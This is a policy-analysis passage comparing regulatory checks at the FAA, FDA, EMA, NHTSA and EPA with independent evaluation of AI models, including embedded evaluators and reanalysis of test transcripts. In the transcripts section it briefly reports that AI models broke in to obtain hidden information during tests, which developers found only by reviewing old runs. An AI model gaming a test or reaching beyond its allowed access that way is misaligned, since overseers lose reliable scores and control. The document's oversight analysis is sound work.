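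The Special Committee's main evidence was the safety record of American aviation. Between the 1996 and 2019 financial years, while the FAA relied on designees, deaths on air carriers fell from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers. But 1996 was an unusually deadly year to start from, and the figure covers only American carriers, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on the two foreign airlines. It also doesn't separate the effect of delegation from the effects of better engines, training and air traffic control. The Special Committee described its approach as collaborative and said that its job was not to find fault, which left it poorly placed to discover what Boeing had concealed.

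The timing suggests that delegation was not the main reason the FAA missed the fault in MCAS. When Boeing strengthened MCAS in March 2016, the FAA had not yet delegated its approval, and FAA engineers still missed the change. The agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing had not listed MCAS among them.

Concealment explains much of that. In January 2021 Boeing was charged with deceiving the FAA about MCAS and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off a trial while a company meets their conditions. The company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines that had bought the aircraft. Boeing could have deceived an agency that employed every checker itself in the same way, because the agency would still have depended on Boeing to describe the design. But Boeing had told some FAA staff about the redesign,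 and poor communication between the agency's offices kept the information from others. The FAA could also have asked for the safety assessment before it gave up its review.

The FAA's own weakness is clearest after the Lion Air crash, when it had been warned of the danger. In November 2018 it estimated that, without a software fix, MCAS would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The expected death rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. The FAA itself, rather than a designee, still decided to let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the fix. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed within four months. The Department of Transportation OIG later concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which suggests that stricter compliance with it would not have been enough.

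Delegation deserves less blame than the House committee gave it, but still a serious share. Boeing employees who legally represented the FAA knew things the agency badly needed to know and did not tell it. Requiring them to report safety concerns directly to the FAA, and protecting those who did, would have addressed this problem more precisely than banning delegation. A ban would have given the FAA's few engineers far more work without making Boeing more candid.

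### The 2020 Act and the expert panel

Congress kept delegation but tried to fix it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The act repealed the 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to speed up certification by making full use of designees, and it stopped the agency from rewarding staff for meeting certification deadlines.

Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject each person a company nominates to its ODA unit. The law forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners to threaten or harass unit members, or to give them other work that interferes with their duties. The FAA must also assign its own advisers to the units of the largest manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the company may stop these advisers and the unit members from talking to each other. This last rule comes closest to fixing what went wrong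 with MCAS, because a worried unit member now has someone at the FAA to call. The Act also requires the FAA to audit every unit, but only once every seven years.

The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about a design, including how its automated systems work and can fail, and to continue doing so as they learn more. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. The FAA may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. Under that rule, FAA staff would have had to examine Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating final approval of MCAS to the company.

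The Act also created a panel of 24 experts to examine how manufacturers of large airliners used their ODA units. Its members included people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with such units. The panel reported in February 2024, more than three years after the Act. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation against members harder, but that managers could still punish them through their pay and furlough ranking. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the panel addressed 44 of its 53 recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all of them. The emphasis on Boeing may reflect the panel's instructions as much as its view of who was at fault, because Congress had asked it to concentrate on the manufacturers.

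The FAA has been slow to make some of its own reforms. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as still open. One is that the FAA update its rule on changed products to deal properly with new technology in old designs. That rule determined how closely the agency reviewed the MAX.

### Returning Boeing's power to issue certificates

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for two of its models. FAA staff took over issuing them for every new 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after the agency found problems in production. Boeing's ODA unit continued its other work, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorisation for three years.

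The agency then returned the function in stages. From 29 September 2025, according to the FAA, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) said that its findings on production quality and Boeing's had been "comparable" over the previous eight months. Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

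Boeing's unit and the FAA inspected aircraft from the same factories in alternating weeks. This was a reasonable way to compare them, because a general rise or fall in quality should have affected both sets of results. If Boeing's unit had regularly passed defects that the FAA would have caught, it should have recorded fewer defects than the FAA. Similar results are therefore some evidence that the unit applied similar standards to common faults. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of aircraft and how close the results were, and the FAA's announcement gives neither.

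The results can't show how Boeing's unit will behave now that the FAA no longer certifies aircraft every other week. The unit's staff knew which weeks were theirs, and had good reason to be careful while the company was trying to regain its authority. The comparison is also a poor way to tell whether the unit misses rare faults. Suppose that one new aircraft in 500 has a dangerous defect, which the FAA always catches and Boeing's unit always misses. If each certifies 200 aircraft, there is a 67 percent chance that the FAA's batch contains no aircraft with the defect, in which case the two records would look the same.

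A manufacturer's employees and the regulator may also miss the same fault. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted the bolts that should have held it. The FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate, having withdrawn Boeing's authority over MAX certificates more than four years earlier. The FAA could learn more about Boeing's certification unit by making unannounced rechecks of a random sample of the aircraft the unit had just passed.

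None of this shows whether Boeing's designees can be trusted to judge a design, because whoever issues an airworthiness certificate takes the approved design as given, and MCAS was part of that design. The FAA still decides on new versions separately and has been slow to approve them. It cleared the MAX 10, the largest version, only on 20 October 2026, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing had once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023.

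### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which gives them some of a designee's closeness to the product. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

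The evaluators work for these outside organisations, so the developer's managers don't decide their promotions, as Boeing's managers decide those of designees. They can also publish what they find, whereas a designee's findings go to the FAA. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An organisation can refuse to delay, though this may be hard if it hopes to be invited back.

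Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. The team has access similar to a bank examiner's but not the same authority. A bank examiner acts for a government agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank has no right to edit the findings. METR's staff don't act for such an agency and, unlike a designee, can't make findings on the state's behalf.

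The history of MCAS is a reason to look closely at the agreed scope of the work at OpenAI. FAA engineers concentrated on the changes that Boeing had called significant, and the dangerous change was not among them. An AI assessor with a fixed scope could also miss a dangerous change, particularly if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools after the assessor has tested it. Broad access like METR's at Anthropic should make it easier to notice a change that nobody thought to mention. But six people can examine only a small part of a large company's work, so they too will depend on employees willing to report problems.

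The independent testers proposed in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would be closer to designees, since they would work for a federal regulator, but they would not be the developer's employees. The regulator would still need enough engineers to check the testers' work and a rule that serious concerns go straight to the government before the developer can redact them.

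## Company-run drug trials and the FDA's reanalysis of the data

The FDA's own staff judge every application for a new drug, whereas the FAA lets Boeing employees make findings on its behalf. But nearly all the data the FDA's staff judge come from trials that the drug's sponsor designed, paid for and ran, so the agency has had to limit what a sponsor can leave out or alter.

Having drug companies run the trials means the government doesn't have to judge its own work, and investors rather than taxpayers pay for most of the many drugs that fail in human trials. The drawback is that a company with a lot of money at stake picks the dose, the comparison treatment and the clinics.

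### Limiting what the sponsor can hide

In the United States, a dishonest sponsor would find it difficult to run five trials and submit only the two that went well, because the FDA sees the plan for each trial in advance, before the sponsor knows the result. Sponsors must also enter most trials in a public registry, and in a checklist for accepting applications the FDA (2024) tells its staff to ask for any missing registry numbers. The FDA has less control over trials abroad, which a sponsor can start without the agency's permission.

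Before the large final trials, sponsors usually meet FDA staff to discuss the main outcome, the comparison treatment and the number of patients. A sponsor can ask for a written agreement on the design, which the agency may abandon only for limited reasons, such as a new safety problem. This discourages the sponsor from choosing a weak comparison treatment and discourages the FDA from changing its requirements after seeing the results.

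The sponsor should also finalize its analysis plan before its statisticians learn which patients took the drug. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A sponsor that could choose its main outcome after seeing the results would therefore usually have a difference to report.

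Once the results are in, inspectors visit some of the clinics, typically those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. For trials that began after 17 December 2016, the sponsor must submit each patient's data in a standard format, so reviewers can use the same software on every application.

### From dataset to recalculated result

Suppose a company applies to sell a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. It has given the drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000. Its summary reports 40 heart attacks in the drug group and 60 in the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4 percent of such trials. That is below the usual limit of 5 percent, so the trial has succeeded.

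The sponsor sends the FDA two sets of data and the programs that produced its results. The first set contains what the clinics recorded, including every visit, blood test and hospital stay. The sponsor's statisticians derive the second set from the first, with one row per patient showing the treatment, whether the patient had a heart attack, and when. FDA staff use software to check the data's format, and they have 60 days to refuse an application that is too incomplete to review.

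An FDA statistician first runs the planned analysis on the derived data, and should get the sponsor's figures of 40 and 60. The statistician then rebuilds the derived data from the clinics' records and finds three patients on the drug who went to hospital with chest pain and had blood tests that suggested heart damage. The sponsor's rows for them record no heart attack. A medical reviewer, who doesn't know which treatment they took, reads their files and decides that all three had heart attacks, which changes the totals to 43 and 60. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 9 percent of trials, so the trial has failed.

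The reviewers have reclassified three patients out of 2,000, which changes the estimated reduction in heart attacks only from 33 percent to 28 percent. An agency that looked only at the 5 percent limit would treat these two very similar results as opposites. The reviewers also have to search both groups equally hard for missed heart attacks, because searching only among patients on the drug would bias the result against it.

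The FDA's statistician repeats the calculation with different assumptions about people who dropped out, and leaves out one clinic at a time to see whether the result depends on any single clinic. The sponsor has to explain anything odd, and the FDA has a deadline for finishing its review. Several specialists take part in the review. For the gene therapy Zolgensma, the FDA listed separate reviewers for the clinical evidence, the statistics, the toxicology and the site inspections.

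### Rereading the RECORD trial

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes. European regulators commissioned a trial called RECORD when they approved the drug in 2000, according to the *BMJ* article *Rosiglitazone* (2010). The trial compared rosiglitazone plus an older diabetes drug with two older drugs taken together in 4,447 patients. Doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking. In 2007, while RECORD was still running, a pooled analysis of other trials linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks. RECORD found no statistically significant increase in heart attacks.

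Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, reviewed 549 of the trial's case report forms, in which clinics record what happens to each patient. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that he found missing events, missing information and disputed classifications, and that these problems favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. He blamed the open design, which he called "completely inappropriate and biased". Other FDA officials disagreed, partly because they had different views on how reviewers should analyse a sponsor's data, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010).

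In 2010 the FDA severely restricted the drug, and Europe took it off the market. The FDA also required GSK to commission a new assessment of the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD. A senior FDA official explained that the agency could not do this itself because it held only part of the necessary information (Pink Sheet, *Avandia Trial Re-Adjudication Beyond FDA’s Abilities, Agency Officials Say*, 2013). Even an agency that routinely receives patient-level data may lack the hospital letters and test results needed to decide whether a patient had a heart attack.

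The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the work, and GSK paid for it. In *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) describe searching the original records for possible cases of these events. Doctors who did not know which treatment the patients had received then judged 2,210 possible cases. The hazard ratio in the table is roughly the rate of an event on rosiglitazone divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a figure above 1 means the rate was higher on rosiglitazone.

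| Outcome | Original events (rosiglitazone / comparison) | Original hazard ratio | Duke's events (rosiglitazone / comparison) | Duke's hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 | 68 / 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 | 50 / 63 | 0.79 |
| Death from cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 / 71 | 0.84 | 88 / 96 | 0.90 |
| Death from any cause | 136 / 157 | 0.86 | 139 / 160 | 0.86 |

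The two groups of doctors disagreed about the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had classified, or 21 percent. Duke's doctors were more willing to call a cause unknown when the records contained little information, which largely explains why they counted 53 more deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes. But 28 of these were in the rosiglitazone group and 25 in the comparison group, so the overall result hardly changed. Reclassifying three patients had a larger effect in the invented trial because all three were on the drug.

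This largely answers the charge that the trial's staff mishandled reported events in the drug's favour. It does not address events that clinics never reported, which are the main danger when doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. The Duke team added only about 1 percent to the follow-up period, and judged that 35 percent of the events had too little information for a confident decision. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reports that Marciniak thought GSK might not have given Duke complete data, and that he believed the FDA should have sent the data itself. Senior FDA officials rejected his concerns.

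RECORD also had too few heart attacks to settle whether rosiglitazone causes them. Duke's results are compatible with anything from 20 percent fewer heart attacks to 59 percent more. The FDA nevertheless found the results reassuring. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, described the agency's concern as "considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014). The FDA (2015) later ended the last special safety programme for the drug.

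### The altered mouse data behind Zolgensma

Rosiglitazone's reviewers were arguing about how to classify real events. With Zolgensma, the FDA received data that somebody had altered.

Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that often kills infants. Its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, had measured the strength of early batches by giving them to mice with a similar disease. Untreated mice died after about 15 days, so longer survival meant a stronger batch. Staff wrote each mouse's date of death on a card attached to its cage, then copied the date onto a data sheet. The company calculated the batch's strength from these sheets.

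On 14 March 2019 an employee alleged that two senior executives had altered some of the data, mainly the dates of death, or told others to do so. AveXis (2019) says its investigators compared the cage cards with the data sheets and reviewed thousands of records. The company dismissed both executives, at least one of whom denied wrongdoing. AveXis did not tell the FDA about the problem until 28 June, after the agency had approved Zolgensma on 24 May.

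The mouse test was a small part of the application, but Mezher (2019), in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*, quotes an internal FDA memo in which the head of the responsible office called it "critical" for comparing the versions of the therapy used in the early and late human trials. He thought the FDA would still have approved Zolgensma, but later. He had no evidence that anyone had altered the patient data, which were the main evidence that the therapy worked.

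A statistician who recalculated the result from the data sheets would have used the same false dates without knowing it. To find them, an investigator needed the cage cards or an employee willing to speak. However, the FDA's reviewers had already noticed that results from the mouse test varied widely, and AveXis had replaced the test at their request. Reviewers may still recognise weak evidence and ask for something better, even when they can't detect fraud.

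When FDA inspectors visited the laboratory that summer, they learned that four survival times in an earlier batch were wrong by 2 to 19 days. The company had no record of investigating why, according to the FDA's inspection report (2019). AveXis promised to report any credible allegation about data in an application within five business days. The FDA had warned of civil or criminal penalties, but it closed the case in March 2020 without regulatory action (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*). That gives other companies little reason to report data problems before approval.

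### Europe's decisions without raw data

Reanalysis takes skilled staff and time, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has usually managed without it. The EMA can ask for patient-level data but normally works from the sponsor's reports and summaries. If reanalysis often exposed serious faults, we would expect the EMA to approve many drugs that the FDA rejects.

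Officials from the FDA and the EMA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91 percent of first decisions, and on 98 percent after counting resubmissions and re-examinations. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the final decisions differed for only two drugs, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not.

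The agencies' agreement is weaker evidence against reanalysis than it looks. Companies seldom submit a drug with little chance of approval to two agencies, so most applications that reach both will be approved. If each agency approved 95 percent of them and their decisions were statistically unrelated, the two would still agree about 90 percent of the time.

The agencies also often judged different evidence. Many companies applied to the FDA first, and the EMA often saw extra trials or longer follow-up. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually just received the data the EMA already had. The two agencies also share information in joint working groups, and a sponsor that has to give the FDA its patient-level data would take a risk by giving the EMA a misleading summary of the same trial. The EMA may therefore benefit from the FDA's checks without doing them itself.

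Reanalysis can also change a drug's dose, its warnings or the group of patients who may take it, and a count of approvals doesn't show these changes. *FDA first to global follow-on* examines cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its faster routes. In 19 of 28 later European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis.

One of the two disagreements was over ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Europe approved it in 2014. The FDA twice refused to accept an application because it considered the data incapable of showing that the drug worked (FDA 2018). Europe later required another trial in the patients who seemed most likely to benefit, and it did not show any benefit over 18 months, according to the EMA's *Translarna*. Europe has since withdrawn its approval, and MedCity News (2026)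 reports that the company gave up its American application in February 2026. The FDA's caution looks right, but the case is a weak argument for reanalysis because the FDA rejected the evidence before a full review.

A better test would have one team of reviewers decide from the summaries and another from the patient-level data, and count how often their decisions differed. In September 2022 Europe began a less rigorous pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data, and by December 2023 it had included five applications. In a survey reported in the EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83 percent of respondents thought having the data at the start added value. Of those asked about using the data to choose clinics to inspect, 93 percent saw a benefit.

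Participants thought that statistical reanalysis helped most with complicated applications and drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. They also said that European regulators needed more expertise in statistics and programming. These are only participants' opinions, and a company with something to hide was unlikely to volunteer. Europe has extended the pilot "until further notice", according to Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews*.

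Researchers outside the agencies have also tried to reanalyze trial data. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, picked 62 trials at random from 292 behind European approvals and asked the sponsors for patient-level data. They received it for ten trials, after a median wait of 253 days. Companies with data-sharing policies had sponsored 40 of the other 52.

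All ten reanalyses supported the original conclusions, although five did so only after further checks against the sponsors' analysis plans. This is encouraging, but companies may be more willing to share data when they are confident of the result. The sample is also small. If one trial in ten had a serious error, a random sample of ten would include no such trials about 35 percent of the time. For one of the ten trials, Siebert and colleagues reproduced the numbers but thought the published article made the drug sound better than its main result justified.

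### The transcripts behind an AI test score

When an AI developer releases a model, it often publishes a document with test scores and a few selected examples, which is equivalent to a drug sponsor's summary tables. The equivalent of patient-level data is the full transcript of every test run, with the prompt, everything the model wrote and every tool it used. The equivalent of the sponsor's analysis programs is the scoring code, including the instructions for any second model that grades the answers. An evaluator would also need to know which version of the model the developer tested, how many attempts it allowed and which runs it discarded.

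Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20 percent of attempts at a hacking task. It reports 18 successes in 100 attempts. But in 15 of the failures, according to the transcripts, the test software crashed before the model had finished. Without those runs, the model succeeded in 18 of 85 attempts, or 21 percent. The evaluator has to decide whether it is fair to exclude the crashed runs, as with patients who drop out of a drug trial. That decision is easier if the developer set a rule for crashes before testing.

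Transcripts can also reveal behavior that nobody was scoring. Anthropic found the first of its models' break-ins by reviewing old test runs. A score that recorded only whether the model found the hidden information would not have shown where the model got it.

An evaluator with access to the same version of an AI model can rerun many automated tests in hours, but FDA reviewers cannot repeat a trial with thousands of patients. Reanalysis is therefore most useful for AI tests that are hard to repeat, such as those measuring how much a model helps untrained people with laboratory work. Because these tests are trials with human participants, some of whom will drop out, the methods of drug review apply to them almost unchanged.

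The FDA can refuse an application that lacks patient-level data, but an evaluator of AI models who depends on the developer's cooperation can only ask for transcripts. A set of transcripts that looks complete may still omit runs with unfavorable results. To check for omissions, the evaluator would need the logs from the computers that ran the tests, just as AveXis's investigators needed the cage cards.

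## Government test facilities for vehicles, aircraft and vaccines

A regulator that recalculates a company's results still depends on the company's measurements. To check those measurements, the regulator has to repeat them in its own laboratory or pay another laboratory to do so.

Such a confirmatory test can resemble these laboratories' other work. In research, the agency studies general questions, such as how quickly smoke fills a cabin, and no company passes or fails. Consumer ratings help buyers compare products, and a car with one star out of five is still legal. In approval testing, the official test is itself the evidence for approval, as in Europe, where a new car model must pass tests that a government-appointed laboratory runs or witnesses. A confirmatory test adds to the company's own evidence, so an agency can test only a sample.

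### NHTSA's contractors and its Ohio laboratory

NHTSA buys cars from dealers for its compliance programme so that it tests what a customer would get. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, contractors do all the testing, following a step-by-step procedure that the agency writes and manufacturers can read. If a car fails, its manufacturer may check the instruments' calibration, examine the car and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then decide whether to investigate further. If the manufacturer won't recall the car, the agency must hold a public hearing before making a final decision.

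The programme is small, with 118 vehicle tests and 373 equipment tests listed for the year to March 2025 in NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. The equipment includes child seats, brake hoses and motorcycle helmets. In its 2026 budget request, NHTSA (2025) credited compliance tests with recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and pieces of equipment since 2022. That is a small share of all recalls, which covered more than 35 million in 2024 alone.

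The compliance programme spent $14.8 million in the 2024 financial year and received $12.5 million for 2025. NHTSA asked for $8.5 million for 2026. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows that Congress cut the wider enforcement budget from $19.3 million to $15.7 million between 2025 and 2026, while the agency's staff fell from 782 to 590. A separate programme produces the star ratings and tests a large share of each year's new models.

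NHTSA has its own laboratory, the Vehicle Research and Test Center in East Liberty, Ohio. Its staff standardise crash dummies, study crash avoidance and cybersecurity, and investigate suspected defects, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Research & Testing*. Owners send the agency about 80,000 complaints a year, and for some of them engineers have to work out what might have gone wrong and try to reproduce it. This work would be hard to contract out because, unlike in confirmatory testing, nobody knows in advance which test to run.

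### The emissions laboratory in Ann Arbor

The EPA tests vehicles in its own laboratory, where 436 scientists and engineers worked in 2017, according to E&E News' *The lonely fight to save an EPA lab from Trump's climate cuts*. The laboratory is part of a programme that also writes vehicle standards and regulates fuels. The programme spent $111.6 million in the 2025 financial year and had the equivalent of 325 full-time staff, according to the EPA's *Science and Technology* (2026). For 2026 it has $109.8 million and about 266 staff. The agency expects to review about 4,900 requests for vehicle and engine certificates in 2027.

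After a manufacturer submits its test results for a new model, EPA staff decide whether to retest the car. They pick some cars at random and others because of new technology or an earlier problem. According to the EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, the agency repeats tests on 10 to 15 percent of the vehicles that manufacturers test.

These repeat tests also keep measurements consistent between laboratories. If the same car's measured emissions are 8 percent lower at the manufacturer's laboratory than at Ann Arbor, one of the laboratories has a fault. If it is the manufacturer's, the results for every car tested there may have the same error, which the EPA could not discover by reading applications.

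Because some faults appear only with age, the EPA borrows about 150 cars a year from private owners in southeast Michigan, most of them two or three years old. According to the EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing*, owners receive a cheque, a car wash and a tank of fuel. The sample contains only volunteers, and owners who have tampered with their exhaust systems are unlikely to volunteer.

Agency staff also inspect companies on site. Blubaugh (2021), in *EPA vehicle and engine compliance*, counts 91 such inspections from 2014 to 2017, across all types of vehicle and engine. Sixteen were formal audits that ended in a pass or fail. Inspectors found faulty measurement software, missing records and the wrong test fuel, without needing a second laboratory.

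### The FAA's pilots, fires and crash sleds

FAA test pilots check a new design by flying the manufacturer's aircraft, so the agency needs skilled staff rather than its own airliners. The pilots repeat manoeuvres such as stalls and landings with an engine shut down. After Boeing rewrote MCAS following the two crashes, FAA pilots and engineers spent three days in the summer of 2020 testing the changes in a Boeing aircraft.

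The FAA's laboratories mostly do research. At the William J. Hughes Technical Center near Atlantic City, New Jersey, engineers burn cabin materials, drop sections of fuselage and test air traffic control systems. In 1996 fuel vapour exploded in a tank on TWA flight 800, killing 230 people. An industry advisory group later concluded that filling fuel tanks with inert gas would cost too much. The centre's engineers built a simpler system and flight-tested it with Airbus and NASA, and in 2008 the FAA issued a rule that made tanks much less likely to explode. Without the laboratory, the agency would have found it much harder to dispute the industry's cost estimate.

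The Civil Aerospace Medical Institute in Oklahoma City studies the people on board aircraft. Its scientists look for drugs and alcohol in samples from pilots killed in crashes, test seats on an impact sled and time volunteers escaping from a mock cabin. In the winter of 2019–20 the institute ran evacuation trials with more than 700 volunteers and found that the seat spacing then in use did not slow them down. But all the volunteers were fit adults aged 60 or younger, and the head of the FAA later acknowledged that the results might not hold for other passengers.

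### When cheating pays

All these agencies test only a sample, so they depend partly on companies' fear of being caught. A company that cares only about money will cheat if *G* is greater than *p* × *F*, where *G* is what it gains by selling a product that breaks the rules, *p* is the fraction of products the regulator tests, and *F* is the total cost to the company if the regulator finds the violation. This assumes that a test always finds the violation.

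Suppose a carmaker can save $200 on each of 100,000 cars by fitting a part that doesn't meet a safety standard, so *G* is $20 million. If NHTSA tests one model in ten, *F* has to exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. The largest fine NHTSA could impose for a related series of violations in 2025 was about $139 million. A recall at $1,000 a car would add $100 million, bringing the total to about $239 million, which is enough.

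The Clean Air Act allows fines of more than $50,000 per car, or over $5 billion for the same 100,000 cars. At the maximum fine, the EPA would need to test only one model in 250 to cancel out a gain of $20 million. Companies usually settle for far less than the maximum, but a small laboratory can deter a large industry if the penalty is high enough.

NHTSA's chance of catching a particular violation is much lower than one in ten. If there are 300 models on sale and 40 standards, there are 12,000 combinations to test, and 118 vehicle tests cover about 1 percent of them. At that rate, *F* would have to exceed $2 billion. Lawsuits from injured customers are probably a greater threat to a carmaker than NHTSA's test programme.

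A large fine also does little to deter a company that couldn't pay it. A small manufacturer with $30 million in assets can lose at most that amount, so if regulators test one model in ten, its expected loss is only $3 million.

*F* also depends on the assumption that a test always finds the violation. If tests find only half of violations, *F* has to double. Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise the standard test, so repeating it more often would not have found the violation. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) reports that outside experts had expected American penalties and the risk to a company's reputation to prevent such a fraud.

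Finally, deterrence works only on people who know they are breaking the rules. If a company believes that a dangerous product is safe, testing one product in ten will leave most such products on the market. A recall can often fix a dangerous car before many people are hurt, but a vaccine recall may come too late.

### Live virus in the Cutter vaccine

On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the American government licensed it within hours. Manufacturers made the vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. During the 1954 trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had each tested every batch. Once the vaccine was on sale, the government released most batches after reading the manufacturer's test records.

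In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control, injected monkeys with samples of the new polio vaccine. Some of those that received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, became paralysed, which meant that it contained live virus. Eddy told her superiors and showed them photographs. Accounts differ on how far up her warning went, but Cutter still got its licence.

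Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received Cutter's vaccine, often in the injected limb. The company withdrew it on 27 April. By the usual estimate, about 120,000 doses contained live virus and about 40,000 children had a mild form of polio. The vaccine paralysed more than 160 people and killed ten, counting the relatives and neighbours whom the children infected.

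Cutter released live virus unintentionally. Clumps of material in the vaccine had probably protected some of the virus from the formaldehyde, and the company's safety tests used too little vaccine to find it reliably. Suppose one dose in 1,000 is infectious in a batch of 100,000. A test of 500 doses will miss the virus 61 percent of the time, and the batch will go out with about 100 infectious doses. A test of 1,500 doses will still miss it 22 percent of the time. Cutter had also thrown away about a third of its batches after finding live virus in them. This was a strong sign that its process was unreliable, but the rules did not require the company to report the discarded batches.

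The government suspended the whole vaccination programme in May while it inspected the factories. It then required better filtration, larger test samples and records of every batch, including those that failed. It also set up a bigger agency, the Division of Biologics Standards, whose work later passed to the FDA. Today the FDA can require a vaccine maker to send samples and test records for each batch, and to hold the batch until the agency releases it. FDA scientists test some batches and check only the records for others.

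The United States has had no similar outbreak from killed polio vaccine since. Better manufacturing probably contributed as much to this as the government's tests, because no sample of practical size can reliably detect very rare live virus. In 1954 the government had the facilities and expertise to test the vaccine on monkeys, and it got the right result, but no rule required a failed test to stop the vaccine.

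### Toyota's software and NASA's engineers

By contrast, NHTSA in 2010 had the cars and a test track but few people who could judge the cars' software. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Many owners and lawyers suspected that the electronic throttle, which replaced the cable between pedal and engine, was also making cars speed up by themselves.

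At NHTSA's request, 30 NASA engineers spent ten months on the question, according to the announcement reproduced in *NASA's Toyota Study* (2011). They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, looked for faults in the circuits and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation. Meanwhile, NHTSA's own engineers looked for mechanical causes at the Ohio laboratory. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, they also checked whether the failures the investigators had devised could happen on a real road.

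The NASA team found no evidence that faulty electronics had caused any large, unintended acceleration. It did find tin whiskers, hair-like growths of metal that can cause short circuits, in a faulty pedal sensor. It also showed that two particular sensor faults together could open the throttle. In NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), the team cautioned that the lack of evidence did not clear the system, because no realistic amount of testing could prove such complex electronics free of errors.

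Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood overstated the engineers' finding. They had reported that they could not find an electronic cause, but IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as announcing that "the jury is back" and that there was no electronic cause.

Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that the investigators had examined too few vehicles and components, and that Toyota and its consultants had heavily influenced the result. A court case later gave some support to its complaint about the investigators' dependence on Toyota.

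In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury considered a 2007 crash in which a Toyota Camry sped out of control, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months, longer than NASA had. He testified that one corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop part of the software and leave the throttle open, and that the backup systems might not respond. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct such errors.

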